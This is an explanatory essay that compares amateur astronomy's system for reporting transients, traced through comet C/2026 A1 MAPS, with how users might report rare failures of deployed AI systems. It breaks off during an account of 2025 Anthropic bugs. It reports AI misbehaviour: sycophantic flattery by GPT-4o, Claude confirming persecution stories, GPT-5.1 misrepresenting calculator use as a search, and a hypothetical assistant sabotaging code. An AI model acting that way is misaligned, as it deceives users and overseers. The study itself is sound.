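# Amateur astronomy networks as a model for user reporting of rare AI failures

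## How amateur sky discoveries are made and checked, and how AI failures compare

Amateur astronomers study the sky unpaid, mostly for pleasure, and some also search for new objects. When one of them finds a comet or an exploding star, the discovery goes through an international system, about 140 years old, with fixed rules for reporting it, checking it, announcing it and crediting the finder. Users of AI systems seem, at first glance, to be in a similar position. They vastly outnumber the staff of AI companies, they see behaviour that no test covered, and occasionally one of them encounters a failure that almost nobody else has seen. Whether their reports could be as useful as the amateurs' depends on what makes the astronomers' system work and how much of that carries over to software.

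### Transients and the people who look for them

A transient is an object or brightening in the sky that appears, moves or fades within hours to months. Transients include comets, which are lumps of ice and dust that grow a hazy envelope of gas near the Sun; novae, which are sudden flare-ups on the surface of a burnt-out star; and supernovae, in which a whole star explodes. The International Astronomical Union (IAU), the world body of professional astronomers, has a short guide for people who think they have found one, called *How to Report a Discovery*. The finder first has to rule out an artefact of the instrument, such as a ghost image from a bright object nearby, and should observe the object again on a second night. The finder then checks whether it moves, since a moving object could be a comet or an asteroid, while a stationary one could be a nova or a supernova. After that, the finder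 looks up the position in catalogues to see whether the object is already known.

Amateur discoverers work in very different ways. The classic comet hunter searches the sky by eye, as Kaoru Ikeya and Tsutomu Seki did in Japan in September 1965. *New Kreutz Sungrazer C/2026 A1 (MAPS)* (Sekanina, 2026) reports that they found the same comet within about 15 minutes of each other. Other amateurs rarely handle a telescope. In *The contribution of the modern amateur astronomer to the science of astronomy*, Romanov (2022) describes his own work as a self-taught Russian observer who had not yet been to university. He found 80 variable stars, most of them by searching data published by professional surveys, and two possible supernovae that everyone had missed on photographic plates from the early 1990s. In the summer of 2022 he found three novae in the Andromeda Galaxy on images from telescopes that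 he controlled or booked over the internet. He also obtained a spectrum of the first one, its light spread out by colour, which confirmed that it was a nova.

Professionals now find most comets, but amateurs with small telescopes still sometimes find them first, and it helps to choose where to look. *Comets discovered in 2026* (2026), a running list by the British Astronomical Association (BAA) Comet Section, had more than fifty entries by 1 December, most of them from professional surveys such as Pan-STARRS in Hawaii. Two entries are named after MAPS, a survey by four amateurs in Chile, and two after the Chinese comet hunters Guoyou Sun and Xing Gao. Sun and Gao made their January find fairly close to the Sun in the sky, in an area they had deliberately been searching. MAPS covers much of the southern sky every month and uses a lot of computing to process the images.

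### Where the reports go

A clearinghouse receives discovery reports, has them checked and announces the confirmed ones. A report is confirmed when another observer, instrument or test provides independent evidence that what was reported is real. Three clearinghouses matter to amateurs.

The oldest is the Central Bureau for Astronomical Telegrams (CBAT). According to CBAT's website, a comet that grazed the Sun in 1882 prompted the bureau's founding. The editors of the *Astronomische Nachrichten*, then the leading astronomical journal, set it up in Kiel so that astronomers anywhere could report discoveries and hear of others' in time to observe them. The telegrams were sent in code to guard against mistakes. According to the IAU's *Commission 6 Astronomical Telegrams* (2016), the First World War pushed the work to Copenhagen, the IAU adopted the Copenhagen office as its official bureau in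 1922, and in 1965 the bureau moved to Cambridge, Massachusetts, where it remains. Electronic circulars replaced the telegrams in the 1990s.

CBAT's main value is that it checks reports. It receives thousands of emails a year, mostly from the general public, and experienced staff separate the discoveries from false alarms, which are reports that turn out not to describe a real transient (or, in the case of AI, a real failure). The IAU document describes this filtering as the bureau's hallmark, but the bureau's own director signed that passage, so the praise should be discounted somewhat. According to the same pages, the bureau was poorly funded. Subscriptions paid for less than one full salary, and in 2015 the IAU dissolved the commission that had linked it to the bureau.

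The Minor Planet Center (MPC), also in Cambridge, handles solar system objects that move against the stars. According to the Minor Planet Center's *Newsletter* (2023), it is the only place in the world that collects measured positions of asteroids and comets. Its staff match new measurements to known objects, compute orbits and assign designations. Its best feature for amateurs is a pair of public web pages.

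The first is the NEO (near-Earth object) Confirmation Page. It lists new finds under temporary labels and gives their predicted positions, so that anyone with a suitable telescope can look for them again. An object goes on the page if its motion suggests that it comes near the Earth, or if somebody suspects it is a comet. The Minor Planet Center processes these reports before all others, according to its *MPC Processing*. Under the Center's *Notes on the NEO Confirmation Page*, an entry comes off once observers have established the orbit, if the object proves to be already known, an artificial satellite or a mistake, or if too few people find it again. The second page, the Center's *The Possible Comet (and A/ objects) Confirmation Page*, lists objects that move like comets, or that somebody thinks are showing a comet's haze, until observers determine whether they are comets.

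The Central Bureau for Astronomical Telegrams (CBAT) opened a similar page for novae and supernovae on 1 January 2011. Registered observers could post to it without waiting for staff. CBAT's *Transient Objects Confirmation Page* (2011) announced that a supernova would from then on get its final name only after somebody had taken its spectrum.

That arrangement could not keep up with the number of supernovae being discovered. According to Yaron's *Overview of the Transient Name Server (TNS)*, robotic surveys had raised the yearly count from a few tens to hundreds and then thousands, while people still did nearly all of the naming by hand. At an IAU meeting in August 2015, the supernova researcher Paolo Mazzali complained that the year's names had only reached 2015T. Because the letters run in order, only twenty supernovae had been named in more than seven months, and many others confirmed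 by spectrum still had no name. The Transient Name Server took over naming on 1 January 2016. Its software checks whether a reported object is new or already on file, assigns a name and records the credit. Amateurs also report there, although other computers send the vast majority of reports.

Nikolai Samus, who worked on the main catalogue of variable stars, was "deeply concerned" about automated naming, according to the IAU document, because the catalogue already contained ordinary pulsating stars with supernova names. Those mistakes dated from the years of strict human vetting, so they could also be an argument against human vetting. A suspected nova in our galaxy still goes to CBAT first. The American Association of Variable Star Observers (AAVSO) warns in *What do I do when I discover a new variable star?* that a finder who reports to the AAVSO first may delay the confirmation and lose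 the credit.

### One comet, from first image to name

MAPS, a survey for near-Earth asteroids, is named after the surname initials of Alain Maury, Georges Attard, Daniel Parrott and Florian Signoret. Maury recounts their best-known find in San Pedro de Atacama Celestial Explorations' *The discovery of comet C/2026 A1 MAPS* (2026). He describes all four as amateurs, though the word here does not mean unskilled. Maury had worked as an engineer at several observatories, including Palomar in California and La Silla in Chile, before he founded his own in the Atacama Desert. The other three are professional computer scientists. Parrott took no part in the observing but wrote the detection program, Tycho Tracker, which astronomers now use widely.

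The team uses four 28-centimetre telescopes, small by professional standards, which sit side by side and together cover a strip of sky 3.3 by 8.8 degrees. For each field, the cameras take 36 exposures of 30 seconds. A moving object shifts slightly between exposures, so simply adding them together would smear its light until it vanished into the background. The program Tycho Tracker first shifts each exposure along a guessed path, then adds them. If the guess matches the object's real motion, its light adds up in one spot and a faint dot appears. Nobody knows the speed or direction of an undiscovered object, so the program tries an enormous number of paths on graphics cards. It then removes asteroids already in the MPC's catalogue, and the team's own software grades the remaining candidates by how likely they are to be real.

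On 13 January 2026 this led to the discovery of a comet. The first images were taken at about 00:40 Chilean time (converted from the time given by the BAA Comet Section). Maury had spent the evening showing the sky to two American visitors. When he got home and checked the processing computer, he found two objects marked "high unknown", meaning very probably real and in no catalogue. The second had a faint halo, which an asteroid does not have. A known object and a distant artificial satellite still had to be ruled out, as the survey often picks up the James Webb Space Telescope. At 1:41 Maury wrote to the group, "I believe that 4721 is a comet."

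Meanwhile he sent the measured positions to the MPC and pointed a second, 35-centimetre telescope at the same spot. At about 2:20 he filed a separate report describing the object's comet-like appearance. The second telescope's image showed a blurry patch, as expected for a distant comet. By the time that image was ready, the MPC had put the object on the NEO Confirmation Page as 6AC4721. The label encodes the date, the telescope and the field, so anyone on the team can trace it back to the original images.

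At this point the evidence was only six positions over two hours, and the confirmation page listed 2,000 different orbits that fit them. The MPC's solutions looked like a comet's orbit, but Maury's own program gave one more like an asteroid's. He wrote to Daniel Green, the director of CBAT, to ask for the name MAPS if the object was confirmed, and went to bed without knowing whether it would be.

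Later on the 13th other observers saw the haze for themselves, and the MPC moved the object to the possible-comet page. On the 14th Alan Hale photographed it with a telescope in South Africa. Norman (2026), in *Potentially bright 'sungrazing' comet discovered*, printed that image and still called the object a candidate. Its path resembled that of the Kreutz comets, a family of fragments from one giant comet, which pass extremely close to the Sun. (The comet of 1882 that led to the founding of CBAT was another of them.)

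The positions were now public, so people who had never spoken to the MAPS team could test the claim. On 18 January, Nick James of the BAA forced the orbit to include an earlier passage of the Sun in 1106, when one of the great Kreutz comets had appeared, and the positions fitted almost as well as before. In *Interesting comet discovered by amateurs on January 13th 2026* (James, 2026), he called the family membership "fairly certain" but added that some older images did not fit so well. The family membership held up, but with a few more weeks of data, Sekanina placed the earlier passage in the fourth century instead of 1106.

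Comet C/2026 A1 (MAPS) received its name on 20 January, seven days after the first images, and the MPC and CBAT each issued a circular for it. Maury credits CBAT with the whole name. But Green, in a description of the procedure that the BAA Comet Section quotes in connection with a later comet, says the MPC gives the designation and an IAU working group, on which he sits, gives the name.

The two clearinghouses disagreed about which data to use. Sam Deen, who searches old images for new comets, had found this one in images dating back to 18 December. CBAT used the positions from those images, but the MPC left them out because it feared they would degrade the orbit. Leaving out doubtful observations can also make an orbit less precise. By mid-February, Sekanina's comparison shows, the orbit that included the older images gave the comet's period to within 28 years, while the MPC's orbit gave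 it to within 518.

The system is not always this quick. The BAA Comet Section gives an example from the autumn. A fairly bright comet was found on 14 September, and amateurs had a good orbit for it within days, but the MPC did not designate it until 7 October. By then CBAT had stopped waiting and announced the comet itself. The Comet Section is openly irritated with the MPC about such delays in its list, which does not include the MPC's side.

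Comet MAPS was discovered 81 days before its closest approach to the Sun, which gave astronomers time to prepare. The previous record for a Kreutz comet found from the ground was 32 days, set by Ikeya and Seki. MAPS fell apart on 4 April, about two hours before its closest approach.

### Deployed AI systems and their failures

A deployed AI system, such as a chatbot, coding assistant or automated help desk, is a trained model that a company has put into service, usually with instructions, filters and links to other software. The company that runs the system is called the provider, and it holds the logs of what users typed and what the system returned.

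A failure is behaviour that goes against the system's stated purpose, its policy or reasonable expectations of safety. If a user tells a cooking assistant about a peanut allergy in the family, and forty messages later it suggests a sauce made with peanut butter, that is a failure even if the user notices the mistake. A flaw is the underlying condition that makes a failure possible, whether or not it has caused harm. For example, the assistant may stop following early instructions once a conversation gets long, and this flaw exists even when nobody mentions an allergy. An incident is an event in which a failure has caused harm, loss or a breach of policy. It would be an incident if the user made the sauce, a child ate it and the family spent the night in hospital. Users mostly see failures and have to guess at the flaws behind them, but a good report of a failure might prevent an incident.

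A user's report would need much the same handling as Maury's. Someone first has to triage reports, sorting them by credibility, severity and destination. Someone then has to confirm the failure, and for software the obvious way is to reproduce it under known conditions. The difficulty of this work depends heavily on the base rate, the share of incoming reports that are true. Providers can also run monitors, automated systems that scan an AI system's traffic for signs of failure or misuse. Monitors are the closest AI equivalent of the big professional surveys, and users, like amateurs, would be most useful where the automated search is weak.

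The table sets out six conditions on which the two settings seem to differ. Each is something to test against evidence.

| Condition | Amateur astronomy | Deployed AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Access | A shared sky | A private conversation, visible to the user and, through the logs, to the provider |
| Prior knowledge | Public catalogues of known objects | No comparable catalogue of known failures |
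| Prediction | Physical law gives the next position | Output is partly random, so the same request can get a different answer |
| Stability | The object stays the same object | The provider can change the software at any time |
| Reporters | Skilled hobbyists | Mostly casual users |
| Bad reports | Mostly honest error | Honest error or possible manipulation |

The astronomy column makes the process look tidier than it is. In September 2026, a comet last seen years earlier returned several degrees from its predicted position. A volunteer identified it within days of its first listing on the possible-comet page, but according to the BAA Comet Section it had been listed there six times by 23 November, under a succession of temporary labels. Duplicates can therefore get through even when people can check reports against a catalogue and the law of gravitation. AI users have neither aid, and two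 who encounter the same flaw may describe it in entirely different words.

Observers could use gravity to calculate where comet MAPS would be on any given night, which was what they needed to confirm it, but they could not reliably predict how bright it would get. Forecasts for April ranged from third magnitude, a middling naked-eye star, to the brightness of Venus, but the comet did not survive to be seen. With an AI system, the most anyone can usually predict is how often a failure will recur, so a single rerun without the failure shows little.

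Some transients disappear soon after they are spotted. On 22 January Hanjie Tan spotted a comet in pictures from SWAN, a camera on a spacecraft that observes the Sun. Amateurs worked out a rough orbit and used it to find the comet in pictures from another space mission. Deen searched deep images from the ground on 20 February and found nothing, probably because the comet had disintegrated. The MPC did not acknowledge the comet until November. The discovery could still be confirmed because a second instrument had happened to record the comet while it existed. An AI failure that disappears with a software update could also leave a second record in the provider's logs, but outsiders cannot open those.

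Most of the thousands of emails CBAT receives come from the general public, so the difference between skilled hobbyists and casual AI users is one of degree. The bureau copes because a few experienced people read the emails. It is unclear whether that could work at the scale of a popular chatbot.

Astronomy offers less of a precedent for dealing with manipulated reports. Green writes in the IAU document that astronomers can be "fiercely protective" of their claims, and he counts diplomacy among the bureau's duties, but nobody can make a comet appear in a stranger's telescope. A user of an AI system can coax it into misbehaving and leave the coaxing out of the report, or edit the screenshot. Someone with a grudge against a provider could do this many times a day with almost no effort.

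## Estimating which rare failures users would notice and report

A failure can be so rare that testers never encounter it and still happen every day once a system is in wide use. Suppose it has probability p in each conversation, and conversations are independent of one another. The chance that it never happens in n conversations is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one occurrence is

1 − (1 − p)^n

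*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that answers a million queries a day and produces something harmful once per million queries, or once a day on average. The chance of at least one harmful answer is 63% on any given day and 99.9% over a week.

The same formula shows how little a test can rule out. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a test of one million. If it doesn't appear, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence only that its rate is below about three in a million. At a billion conversations a day, there could still be up to about 3,000 failures daily.

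Users collectively see all billion conversations, so each of those failures happens in front of someone. Whether anyone else hears about it depends on what that person notices and does.

### From occurrences to reports

The expected number of reports per day is

N × p × v × r

where

- N is the number of conversations per day,
- p is the failure rate, the share of conversations in which the failure occurs,
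- v is the chance that the user notices the failure when it occurs, and
- r is the chance that a user who has noticed it reports it.

The following numbers are only illustrative. If users have a billion conversations a day and a failure occurs in one of every ten million, it occurs 100 times a day. If 10% of the affected users notice it and 1% of those report it, one report arrives about every ten days. Anyone who wants five matching reports before investigating will wait about 50 days. If users notice only one occurrence in 10,000 and the reporting rate stays the same, the first report takes 10,000 days on average, or about 27 years.

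Waits vary a lot around these averages. Even at an average of one report every ten days, there is a 5% chance of receiving none in the first 30 days. A provider that updates its model often may retire the flawed version before the fifth report arrives, without learning that it was flawed.

The average number of occurrences per report is 1/(v × r), which is 1,000 in the first example and a million in the second. This number does not depend on N or p, so heavier traffic makes the first report come sooner but does not reduce the number of people who run into the failure before then. This hardly matters for comets, since an unreported comet almost never does any harm.

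A single average p hides large differences between queries. Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewording of a query could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A failure might therefore fall almost entirely on people who phrase things in a certain way or write in a certain language, and v should then be the chance that those people notice it. The factors v and r also tend to rise together. For example, abuse from a chatbot is hard to overlook and makes people angry enough to complain.

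### How often people report

Feedback buttons provide the nearest thing to a measured r for AI systems. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, analysed nine weeks of logs from a coding assistant used inside Google. The 372 developers gave a thumbs up or down on about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. An automated analysis of their messages classed about 7% of turns, or around 2,500, as negative in tone. Even if all 200 ratings had been thumbs down, the developers would have used the button for only about 8% of the answers that annoyed them.

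Ordinary users press the button even less often. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) sampled 40,000 sessions with a Chinese AI assistant and found 65 dislikes, about 0.16%. In the same sessions, users typed 199 complaints to the assistant itself, about three times the number of dislikes, and 187 dismissive replies. The study also counted about 16,000 less certain signs of dissatisfaction, mostly users repeating or rephrasing a question.

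The estimate of r depends on which of those signs reflect real dissatisfaction. If only the complaints, dismissals and dislikes count, about 14% of dissatisfied users pressed the button. If all the signs count, the figure is 0.4%. Both 1%, as in the example above, and 5% are therefore reasonable guesses. But a button press conveys much less than a report that describes what went wrong, and the most common fault among the bad answers that Hong and colleagues collected was that they were too long. The rate for usable reports of serious failures would presumably be lower, unless serious failures annoy people much more.

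Drug regulators have collected reports of side effects for decades, and researchers have measured how many side effects go unreported. The standard review, *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006), examined how many of the side effects found by intensive monitoring of patients had also reached the reporting system. Across 37 studies from 12 countries, the median share that went unreported was 94%, according to *Why are there deadly drugs?*. The remaining 6% corresponds to v × r rather than to r alone, because a doctor who never connects a rash with the drug does not report it either. This 6% is still sixty times the 0.1% in the example above, but it comes from a system in which most reporters are health professionals. *Factors associated with underreporting of adverse drug reactions by patients* (Costa, Abeijon and colleagues, 2023) puts the patients' share of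 all reports at 9% in 2014.

People sometimes report the worst reactions more reliably than milder ones, but not always. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* gives two very different reporting rates for severe skin reactions. Staff at one Australian centre had reported 71.6% of 81 cases, while Canada's national programme had received reports of only 4% of 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, in which the skin comes off in sheets.

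Reporting rates can differ as much within one place. *Incidence of Guillain–Barré Syndrome Following COVID-19 Vaccination and SARS-CoV-2 Infection* covers a rare nerve disorder in the Valencia region of Spain. A search of health records found 69 cases after vaccination, 19 of which had been reported to the reporting centre. These included 11 of the 18 cases that followed adenoviral vaccines but only 8 of the 51 that followed mRNA vaccines. Perhaps doctors mostly report what they already suspect. If so, users would probably be less likely to report AI failures that nobody has heard of.

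Patients often do not know that they can report side effects. *Comparison of patient-reported adverse drug reactions with pharmacovigilance records in gastrointestinal disorders* surveyed 265 people with digestive disorders. About half had experienced a side effect, and only a quarter knew how to report one. Costa and colleagues found the same lack of awareness in ten of the thirteen studies they reviewed. In six studies, patients also assumed that any drug on the market must be safe, or that its serious side effects were already well known. Some patients complained that reporting took too long, or that nothing had come of earlier reports.

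Chatbot users probably have a different reason for not reporting failures, which is that they already know chatbots make mistakes, so one more hardly seems worth reporting. An amateur astronomer who finds a comet has a strong reason to report it quickly, because it may be named after them.

### Sorting failures by who can see them

While r can be estimated roughly, v is much harder to measure, because that requires a count of failures that does not depend on users noticing them. It also varies far more than r. For failures that anyone can see, v may well be above a half. A user who finds a folder empty knows that something has happened, and few people overlook insults or a page of gibberish.

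Most users would not notice a subtly wrong drug dose, because the answer reads like a correct one and people usually ask because they do not know the right dose. Only an expert can see the failure, so v is roughly the share of experts among the people who get the answer, multiplied by the chance that an expert checks it. If one in a hundred is a pharmacist and one pharmacist in ten looks closely, v is one in a thousand. Nam and colleagues make the same point about code, where a developer may be satisfied with an answer that is plausible but slightly wrong.

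v depends as much on who sees the failure as on the failure itself. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) discusses an AI tool that writes up doctors' appointments, where the reporters are the healthcare workers who use it. Most of them could recognise a wrong dose. Amateurs who search for comets are likewise a self-selected group who know what a faint halo means. A provider could imitate this by asking pharmacists to review drug questions, which would raise v more than adding casual users would.

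Some failures are invisible to any single user, however expert. Dai and colleagues describe a hypothetical bank whose algorithm turns down financially healthy Black applicants more often than comparable white ones. Each rejected applicant sees only their own refusal, which could have many explanations. The bias becomes visible only when somebody compares many applicants' cases.

Deliberate sabotage could be just as hard to recognize. Suppose a coding assistant sometimes inserted a security hole that looked like an ordinary mistake. A careful programmer might find and fix the hole but would have no reason to suspect more than a bug.

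Users like some failures. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for ones that could distort a user's grasp of reality, take over the user's moral judgements, or lead the user to act against their own values. In some, Claude confirmed elaborate stories of persecution. The most common severe form, distortion of reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

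In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, the ones with moderate or severe potential for this kind of harm got more thumbs up than average. A provider that relied on ratings would count them as successes. The researchers measured potential for harm and usually could not see what happened afterwards, so some of these users may have received help they wanted. But in later conversations, a few said they regretted sending messages that Claude had written for them. For failures like these, v may start near zero and rise only after the harm is done.

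The table applies the earlier example (100 occurrences a day, 1% of noticed failures reported) to these cases. The values of v are guesses, chosen to show the range.

| Failure | Assumed v | Average wait for the first report | Occurrences by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| A deleted file | 1 in 2 | 2 days | 200 |
| A subtly wrong dose, mostly lay users | 1 in 1,000 | 2.7 years | 100,000 |
| Sabotage that looks like a slip | 1 in 10,000 | 27 years | 1 million |
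| A small bias, or a failure the user likes | Practically 0 | No useful limit | No useful limit |

No plausible increase in r would make user reports an effective way to detect the failures in the lower rows. Even if every user who noticed the sabotage reported it, the first report would take 100 days and 10,000 occurrences, and the user would probably describe the sabotage as a bug.

### Forecasting from small tests

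The remaining factor is p. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to estimate it from tests in which the failure never happens. Because output varies from run to run, a prompt that gets a harmless answer in one run may have a small chance of getting a harmful one in another. They call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability. Testers can estimate it even for prompts that have never produced a failure.

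Most of the danger comes from the few prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities, and a larger deployment will contain worse prompts than any in the test. To estimate how much worse, Jones and colleagues use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics with which engineers estimate the hundred-year flood from a few decades of river records. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score,

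ψ = −log(−log p)

and plot it against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score higher. For the most dangerous prompts, the points often lie close to a straight line. The researchers fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it to the size of the deployment.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the top 1% have an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶ and the top 0.1% have one of at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, as the prompts become ten times rarer. Extending the straight line means assuming that it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold step, to 2.67 and then to 1.78. The worst prompt in 100,000 would then produce the failure about once in 60 tries, compared with once in 10,000 for the worst prompt in the test.

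From the same line one can work out the chance of at least one failure in the whole deployment. If the prompts have elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, it is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

which becomes the formula at the start of this section when they are all equal. Jones and colleagues found that this total can be high even when no single prompt is particularly dangerous.

They tested the method mainly on requests for instructions on making dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used a sample of 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all the test sizes they tried, 72% of the forecasts for the single worst prompt were within a factor of ten. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about fifty, so some of the misses must have been far larger. The forecasts were too low, which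 is the dangerous kind of error, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

The deployments in these tests were at most a thousand times larger than the samples, while a billion conversations is a million times larger than a thousand test prompts. Jones and colleagues expect the line to hold that far but could not check it. They also drew the test and deployment prompts from the same source, whereas real users' prompts will come from a different one.

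Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, measured the probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word when given real user prompts marked as toxic. The method's forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried. In one split of the data, which they chose to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about sixty.

One problem is that the points may not lie on a straight line. A worse one is that deployment may include a rare kind of prompt that is missing from the test. The line then describes only the common kinds, and fitting a different line won't help if the common prompts carry no information about the rare one. Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its worst scores do follow the line. In their two main experiments, a password game and a simple grid world, this cut the squared forecast error by factors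 of 14 to 60. Both settings are very different from a commercial chatbot.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method that avoids extrapolation. Researchers take recent ChatGPT conversations from users who allow this use, remove the last answer and have the unreleased model write a new one. An automated grader then counts the failures. Because the prompts come from real use, the share of new answers that fail is a direct estimate of p. For 20 kinds of failure, the forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5.

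*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, found that forecasts of how common each failure would be in GPT-5.4 were no better overall than assuming that rates would stay the same as in the previous model. The forecasts were better than that assumption for failures whose rates changed substantially, which are the ones a provider most needs to know about. The largest error was a factor of 21.

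OpenAI also does not expect the method to measure failures that happen less than once in 200,000 messages. Newer techniques can measure rarer failures, but under less realistic conditions. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of some rare failures with as few as 200 queries, but their prompts are artificial strings of words, and they warn against reading the results as rates in actual use.

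### Failures nobody thought to test for

For all these estimates, somebody first has to decide that a specific failure, such as an offensive opening or a chemical recipe, is worth measuring and write a test that recognises it. If nobody has thought of a failure, there are no scores to extrapolate.

OpenAI's simulation goes somewhat beyond this because an automated audit also searches the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour not on the list. In past data, the audit detected that GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search, which few users could have spotted. But the audit covers only misaligned behaviour, such as deception, and Williams and colleagues set its detection threshold at about three in 100,000.

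Users can report failures without a list of what to look for. Dai and colleagues argue that individual reports are valuable precisely because they reveal problems nobody had anticipated. They add that social media, where many such complaints now end up, favours failures that are funny or outrageous and affect nearly everyone. A dull failure that affects a few hundred people will not spread there, so users need another place to report it.

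By a rough estimate, users would be most useful for visible failures that happen between about once in 200,000 conversations and once in ten million. These are too rare for OpenAI's simulation but common enough to produce several reports within weeks. The estimate treats messages and conversations as the same and keeps the example's billion conversations a day, with 10% of failures noticed and 1% of those reported. A failure at the simulation's limit of one in 200,000 would occur 5,000 times a day and produce five reports daily. At one in ten million, five reports would take the 50 days calculated above, and at one in a billion, even the first report would take almost three years.

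That range exists only for the largest services. With a million conversations a day, a failure at the one-in-200,000 limit occurs five times a day and produces one report every 200 days. A small provider would need users to notice and report failures far more often, or would have to pool reports with other companies that run the same model.

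## What users of AI systems have found and missed

If the estimate in the previous section is right, users should help most with visible failures that happen less than once in 200,000 conversations. The best-documented failures that users have helped to expose were more than a thousand times as common. They still provide some evidence about what users notice and how providers respond, but there is much less evidence about rare failures.

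### Everyday algorithm auditing

Researchers were studying how users find faults in software before chatbots became popular. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) quotes a definition of an algorithm audit as repeatedly querying an algorithm and drawing conclusions from its output about how it works and what effects it might have. Experts usually plan and conduct these audits. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term "everyday algorithm auditing" for something similar that users do during their normal use of a product.

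One study collected 15 cases of users investigating problems in AI systems and divided the process into four stages. Somebody notices a problem, tells others, and tests possible explanations with them, and in the best case the company then fixes it. In one case, a researcher named Madland posted a picture of himself and a Black colleague on Twitter, whose software cropped it to show only Madland. Other users tried their own pictures and posted evidence for and against a racial bias. Twitter said it had tested the software for bias before using it. The users' test worked much like the confirmation of comet MAPS, since anyone could upload a photograph and look at the result.

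Company tests miss some failures partly because testers look for problems they already know about. Shen and colleagues describe a team that spent months reducing gender and racial bias in an image captioning program. The team learned only after release that the program labelled mosques and synagogues as churches. In another case, a computer engineer noticed that Google Translate turned Persian condolences into English congratulations when the message was for people from certain countries, such as Lebanon. A tester would have to know both languages and think to try condolences for people from one of those countries to catch this error.

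These cases can't show how often users miss a failure. Shen and colleagues started from well-known examples and searched the news and social media for more, so their collection leaves out any failure that nobody publicized. Most of the 15 are also biases that recur whenever someone tries the right input, which makes them much easier to confirm than a failure that happens once in a million conversations.

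Later researchers have tried to organize users instead of waiting for them to complain. According to *Vipera* (2025), 45 people used a system called WeAudit to examine AI image generators, alone and together, and to write up their findings for developers. The paper's own tool, also called Vipera, adds visual cues and AI suggestions to help people search more systematically. *Who Does What in AI Auditing* (2026) describes two other efforts. In a tool called IndieLabel, a user labels a small part of a program's output and the software estimates how that user would label the rest. At the DEF CON hacker conference, more than 2,000 people attacked chatbots from several companies.

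The same paper points out that no fixed group of auditors can cover everything people might type into a generative system. If 45 people each sent 1,000 prompts, they would have about a 20% chance of encountering a failure that happens once in 200,000 prompts. They could improve their chances by testing likely weak spots, but they would need some idea of what to look for. A chatbot that remembers its user may also fail in ways that a researcher's test prompts never trigger. *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (2026) argues that existing audits, even those carried out by users, can miss such harms.

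### The update that made ChatGPT flatter its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users began complaining about absurd praise right away. When one user jokingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. The example comes from *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Other replies were more worrying. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) cites one in which ChatGPT said it was proud of a user who claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls.

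OpenAI reacted within days to this kind of flattery, which is usually called sycophancy. By Sunday 27 April it was clear that something was wrong, according to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

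Before the release, OpenAI's update had done well in offline evaluations, which are tests on prepared sets of questions, and in A/B tests, in which a company gives a new version to a small group of users and compares the results. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Some of its expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released the update anyway because users liked it.

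Users' approval had also helped cause the problem. OpenAI had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that reward a model during training, and it thinks that this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check. Users' approval then hid the failure in the A/B test, and their public complaints later got it removed.

One possible explanation is that people enjoy flattery until they see that the model flatters everyone. The A/B testers saw only their own conversations, whereas people on social media could compare dozens. The most vocal users may also have had different tastes from the average user. Either way, OpenAI's staff had sensed the fault before users complained, but the public complaints made the company act on it.

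OpenAI removed only the most obviously sycophantic version of the model. The version it restored, from late March, was also sycophantic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that "the last couple of" updates had this fault. OpenAI kept the March version because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier versions. Milder flattery therefore continued for months. ChatGPT had about 500 million users a week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

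### Three bugs at Anthropic in 2025

On 5 August 2025, Anthropic's systems began misrouting some requests for its model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for an upcoming version that could handle much longer inputs. At first this affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, according to Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025). On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread work across its servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of users of Claude Code, the company's programming assistant, had at least one message misrouted, and their follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server.

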